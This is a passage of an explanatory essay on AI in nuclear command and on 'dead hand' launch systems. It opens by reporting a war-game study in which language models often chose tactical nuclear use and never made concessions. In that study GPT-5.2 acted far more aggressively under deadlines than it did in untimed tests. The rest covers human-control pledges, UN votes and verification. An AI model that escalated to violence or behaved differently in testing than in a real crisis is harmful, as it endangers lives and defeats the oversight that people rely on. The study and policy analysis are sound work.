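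On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation described them to the models in words, without numbers to rank them. Occasionally it replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and informed only the side whose action it had replaced.

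| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages refer to the games each model played. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from simulated accidents, though it had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most peaceful action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

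Payne also describes a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. *AI Arms and Influence* builds on a 2025 tournament by Payne and Alloui-Cros, in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions in the prisoner's dilemma, a simple game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. Google's models were ruthless in that tournament too, and OpenAI's cooperated even when opponents exploited them.

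These results are a good reason not to let a language model decide whether to retaliate, but the war game did not test a launch system. The game told the models what their opponent had done, so they did not have to work out from satellite or radar data whether an attack was happening. They could also choose freely among 30 actions, whereas Lowther and McGiffin's software would match an attack to a response that the president had already approved. The two men oppose using a general AI. The tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of research to proliferation and arms control, but it too examines how language models tend to act in scenarios, not how reliable a warning system is.

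GPT-5.2 behaved very differently with and without a deadline, which may be the most important finding for a dead hand. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75%. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole change. But someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious. Engineers would have to test a dead hand in peacetime, but its first real decision would come in a crisis with minutes left.

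## What other nuclear powers have promised, and whether promises can be checked

A country that refuses to build a dead hand could still be destroyed if another country's dead hand launched by mistake. American officials have therefore spent several years asking other nuclear powers to promise that humans will stay in control. Britain and France have made the same broad promise as the United States, China has made a much narrower one, and Russia has made neither.

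### The joint pledge

Most nuclear officials were unfamiliar with the idea as recently as 2021. That year an American commission on AI and national security, led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, recommended restricting the use of AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, then working at the White House, suggested that the government promise not to use AI this way. He told ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials found this weird and asked why anyone would. In his account, the human-in-the-loop sentence got into the 2022 posture review partly because those officials had "bigger fish to fry".

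The United States, Britain and France made a joint version of the promise in 2022, in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. They committed to keeping "human control and involvement" in every action critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Like the American sentence, this covers assessing a warning as well as launching, and does not specify which actions are critical. "Control and involvement" is probably looser than "in the loop", because a person who can stop a machine has some control over it even if it can act without their approval.

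In February 2023 the State Department put almost the same words into the first version of its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which it invited other countries to join. The final version, in November 2023, omitted those words, possibly because most of the countries the department hoped would join have no nuclear weapons. So the dozens of governments that endorsed the declaration promised nothing in it about nuclear launches.

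On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said that the United States, France and Britain had made a "clear and strong commitment" to human control. "We would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation," he added, according to The Japan Times.

In October 2025 the Trump administration joined France and the United Kingdom in restating the three countries' joint pledge at the United Nations (*Explanation of vote*, 2025). This is better evidence of the administration's position than its vaguer domestic remarks about "human control", because the joint wording also covers the actions that inform a decision. But the statement came seven months before Trump rescinded Biden's rules on AI in national security, so it does not show what his officials have thought since.

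### China's narrower sentence

China took longer to persuade. According to Vaddi, the former White House arms control official, American officials tried for a couple of years to get a similar statement from China, and his colleague Tarun Chhabra said in June 2024 that China had declined. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

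This sentence covers only the decision to launch, so China could automate every other step without breaking it. Vaddi would not call it an agreement, since each government had only put the same sentence into its own account of the meeting. He still considered it a success by the standards of arms control with China, and McGuire said the Chinese are rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy.

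China's reluctance to say more fits its general view of nuclear secrecy. The UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) records a Chinese diplomat objecting to uniform standards of nuclear transparency during a debate on a Japanese resolution unrelated to AI. The diplomat said that countries differ in the size of their forces, their policies and their security, and that each should disclose information voluntarily. China has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, and a country with a smaller force may have more to lose by revealing how that force works. China's silence is therefore weak evidence that it has automated anything.

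### Russia's objections

At the same meeting, Russia announced that it would vote against a resolution on AI in nuclear command. Its diplomat said that separating AI from the wider strategic balance was counterproductive, and that nuclear-armed states should discuss such a sensitive subject mainly among themselves. The diplomat also called the resolution premature because countries have not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so any pledge would be speculative and open to many interpretations.

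The complaint about definitions is fair, since Lowther and McGiffin can plausibly claim that even their automatic mode respects some of the American promises. But Russia does not need an international definition to say whether an officer must confirm a launch by Perimeter, and it may prefer not to say. General Khalin claims the modernised system has an automatic mode, and a clear pledge to require confirmation would either rule that mode out or be false. Medvedev's threat also works better if nobody is sure what the system does. These are guesses about motive, and Russia may just dislike discussing its command system with countries that have no nuclear weapons.

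### The vote at the United Nations

The resolution that Russia opposed, 80/23, was the General Assembly's first on this subject. Mexico presented it, and the Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025. It "demands" human control and oversight over nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The word "including" means that the demand also covers systems that run on fixed rules. A second paragraph urges nuclear states to publish policies affirming that command systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". That comes close to describing a dead hand, but only one that uses AI. Neither paragraph is legally binding.

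The Assembly passed the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from the Singapore institute RSIS, notes that no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The United States, Britain and France said in their joint explanation that the resolution did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They had a point, because the resolution describes how AI might help verify disarmament but does not mention that AI might improve early warning. Australia made a similar criticism but voted in favour. Japan, which also wanted more balance, abstained.

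The United States gave a blunter reason for opposing a companion resolution on military AI in general. In its *Explanation of vote*, it rejected "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", though it welcomed talks with other countries outside the UN. It had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, as Klare (2025) notes in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

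Hostility to the UN can't explain the whole nuclear vote, because Britain and France did not oppose the companion resolution, which passed by 167 votes to 5. RSIS suggests that the nuclear states wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. A separate vote on the last paragraph of resolution 80/23 supports this. That paragraph only put the subject on the next year's agenda, but 8 countries voted against it and 44 abstained, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that tracks disarmament votes.

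Some supporters were also disappointed. Countries explained their votes on 3 November 2025, after the Assembly's disarmament committee had approved the draft (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). Egypt regretted that Mexico had weakened the text to win over the nuclear states, which "still elected to turn their back". Switzerland said that the resolution did not address what human control specifically requires for nuclear weapons.

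### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, before a three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI). The Straits Times, in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, also quoted him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

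Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 sentence because it covers all military decisions made with AI, but it requires less human control. Biden and Xi said that people must control the decision, whereas Bessent spoke of decisions that AI "makes" with people "involved". A president who had chosen the responses in peacetime and switched on the automatic mode would arguably be involved in a launch. Bessent was speaking without a script on television, so his choice of verbs may mean little, but outsiders have only his spoken words to interpret.

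The agreement he described does not appear in the written statements released after the talks. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) cites a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That proposal is about AI in general and does not mention military decisions or Trump's answer. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without saying what they were. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the White House did not reply to a request for more information about the agreement.

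The joint declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin covers nuclear weapons but not AI. It repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The rest concerns UN reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. According to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026), the White House and the Russian and Chinese foreign ministries each published a version, and these differ mainly in the order of the names.

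By Vaddi's standard, the written American and Chinese position is therefore no stronger than it was in 2024, and arguably weaker, because Biden and Xi at least published the same sentence. Neither side has said that the Shenzhen understanding replaces that sentence, so the 2024 sentence presumably still stands.

| Commitment | Who made it | What humans must control | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint pledge, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Critical actions that inform or carry out a decision on nuclear use | Policy statement, repeated in 2025 |
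| Biden and Xi, 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Same sentence in two accounts of a meeting |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | 118 states, none with nuclear weapons | Nuclear command systems as a whole | Non-binding resolution |
| Trump and Xi, 2026 | United States, China, according to Bessent | Humans "involved" in military decisions made with AI | Spoken account by one side |

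### Why outsiders could not check

The New START treaty limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026. Governments could check much of it by counting missiles, silos and bombers, which are large and in many cases visible to satellites. A ban on dead hands would be harder to check because it would have to cover something much smaller, perhaps a few lines of software in a secret command post.

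Khalin describes the automated and automatic modes as two ways of running the same system. Inspectors in a Perimeter bunker might find the same antennas, consoles and officers on duty in either mode, so they could not confirm that a launch depended on the officers.

Even if the Russian government showed inspectors the software, they would have to trust that every command post ran the same version and that nobody would replace it after they left. If the system used a trained model, they could not learn from the code what the model would classify as an attack. Few governments would allow even this much access. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that compliance would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to verify.

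A system could also follow the rules until a crisis. Lowther and McGiffin's design would normally run in manual mode, with the president making the decision. An inspector could truthfully report this, and a week later, when a crisis began, the president could switch to automatic mode. To prevent that, a treaty would have to ban the capability as well as its use. But most of the parts are legitimate. The United States wants software that matches an attack to possible responses, and it already has machines that transmit orders. The treaty would have to ban the connection that lets the software trigger those machines without a person.

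Hardware would be easier to inspect. A treaty could require a switch that a person must physically close before any launch order leaves a command post, and engineers could trace the wires. But Russia has many command posts, and this would give some assurance only about the ones inspectors visited.

Spies might learn what inspectors could not, but their record with Perimeter is discouraging. American intelligence watched the 1984 test of the system and mistook it for a routine launch. The outside world learned what Perimeter was mainly because Russians who had worked on it later chose to talk about it.

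Nor can outsiders rely on what governments say about themselves. In most arms control, a cheat hides a weapon that it has. With a dead hand, a country may also claim one that it lacks, to make its threats more frightening. Suppose that a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a country has automated its launches, and that the country then announces that it has. If every country with such a system would announce it, and half of those without one would bluff, the chance that the announcement is true is

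0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 18%.

If only one in twenty would bluff, the chance rises to about 69%. These numbers are illustrative, but an announcement is more informative when bluffing is rarer. Likewise, if countries with a dead hand would sign a pledge as readily as countries without one, outsiders can't use a signature to tell who has one.

### Whether an unverified promise is worth having

Sceptics can point to the sentence that the three leaders repeated in Shenzhen. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to it in 1985, and the leaders of the five permanent members of the Security Council repeated it on 3 January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting at nuclear use (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*). A promise of human control could prove just as empty. It might also constrain the United States more than Russia. An American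 dead hand would need money from Congress and many contractors, so journalists might well find out about it. A Russian one could stay hidden for years, as Perimeter did.

The sceptics' argument is weaker for a dead hand, though, because a country that wants one to deter or frighten an enemy has to tell the enemy about it, and cannot do that while claiming to keep its promise. A pledge would do much less to stop a government that wanted the system only to reassure its own leaders. That motive is one explanation for the Soviet silence about Perimeter. A pledge would also do little to restrain a leader who announced a switch to automatic mode in a desperate crisis, when breaking a promise would be a minor concern.

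An honest country would also lose little if a rival cheated. A country that cheats on a promise about missiles may gain an advantage that its rival has to match. But if Russia secretly automated its retaliation, the main new danger to the United States would be a launch by mistake. An American dead hand would not make that less likely, and it would add a second system that could make mistakes. If Russia instead used automation to threaten NATO, Schwartz and Horowitz would still advise NATO countries against copying it. So even if promises restrain only honest countries, that is a poor reason for the United States to withhold its own.

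Promises can also influence the government that makes them. Officials who must defend a public commitment have a reason to turn it into rules for engineers and commanders. Those rules may prevent careless steps towards automation, especially if they are clear.

### Proposals for firmer commitments

Schwartz and Horowitz want a legally binding agreement among more nuclear powers to ban automated nuclear launch. They accept that nobody could properly verify it, but argue that a formal public commitment would give countries more to lose by cheating. Governments could add to this deterrent by threatening sanctions against any country they caught building such a system. The threat would probably do little against a country already under heavy sanctions, and acting on it would require evidence that intelligence agencies were willing to reveal.

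The proposal would also require each country to write the ban into its own law. The Senate committee's draft would partly do this in the United States. A domestic law would constrain a leader less in a country without an independent legislature or courts, so the requirement would bind the United States more tightly than Russia or China. It might still give Russian and Chinese officials grounds to object.

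Any treaty would first need the definitions that Russia says are missing. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements have to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. RSIS lists some of the questions, including what counts as oversight and how anyone can be held accountable when so much is secret. The meaning of AI is also in dispute. RSIS counts only systems trained on data, so a ban using its definition would leave out a dead hand built on fixed rules, as Perimeter reportedly was. A ban on automated launch by any technology would be safer.

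A minimal rule might require a person with legal authority to approve each launch after an attack has begun. This would forbid Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode but allow Perimeter, as long as the officers in the bunker had that authority and a launch required their action. Russia could then accept the rule without dismantling the system. But the rule would not stop a president from ordering a launch because faulty software had reported incoming missiles. A broader rule could also require people to check the warning, as the 2022 joint pledge implies. Governments would find that much harder to negotiate, because they would have to discuss their warning systems. McGuire also thinks AI has to be used throughout nuclear command, and calls a ban on AI there "profoundly wrong".

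The new three-way dialogue is the most promising place to start, if it happens. The Trump administration rejects UN control over AI but welcomes talks elsewhere, and Russia wants nuclear states to discuss the subject among themselves as part of the wider strategic balance. Talks between the three powers would meet both conditions. Croucher notes that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda, and it would leave out six other nuclear-armed states. The UN has its own discussions, including a three-day exchange on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices.

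Vaddi thinks that putting the existing statements into practice would require each side to understand how the other's military is using AI, which both keep secret. The three governments could begin by telling each other who has to confirm a warning, what happens when satellites and radars disagree, and who takes over if the leaders are out of contact, without revealing any code. A government could lie, but its account would have to match what foreign intelligence agencies already knew.

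Some of these exchanges would help even governments that do not trust each other. Norway had told Russia about its research rocket before the false alarm of January 1995, but the notice never reached the radar operators. Passing on such notices more reliably would make a mistaken launch less likely, whether a person or a machine was judging the signal.
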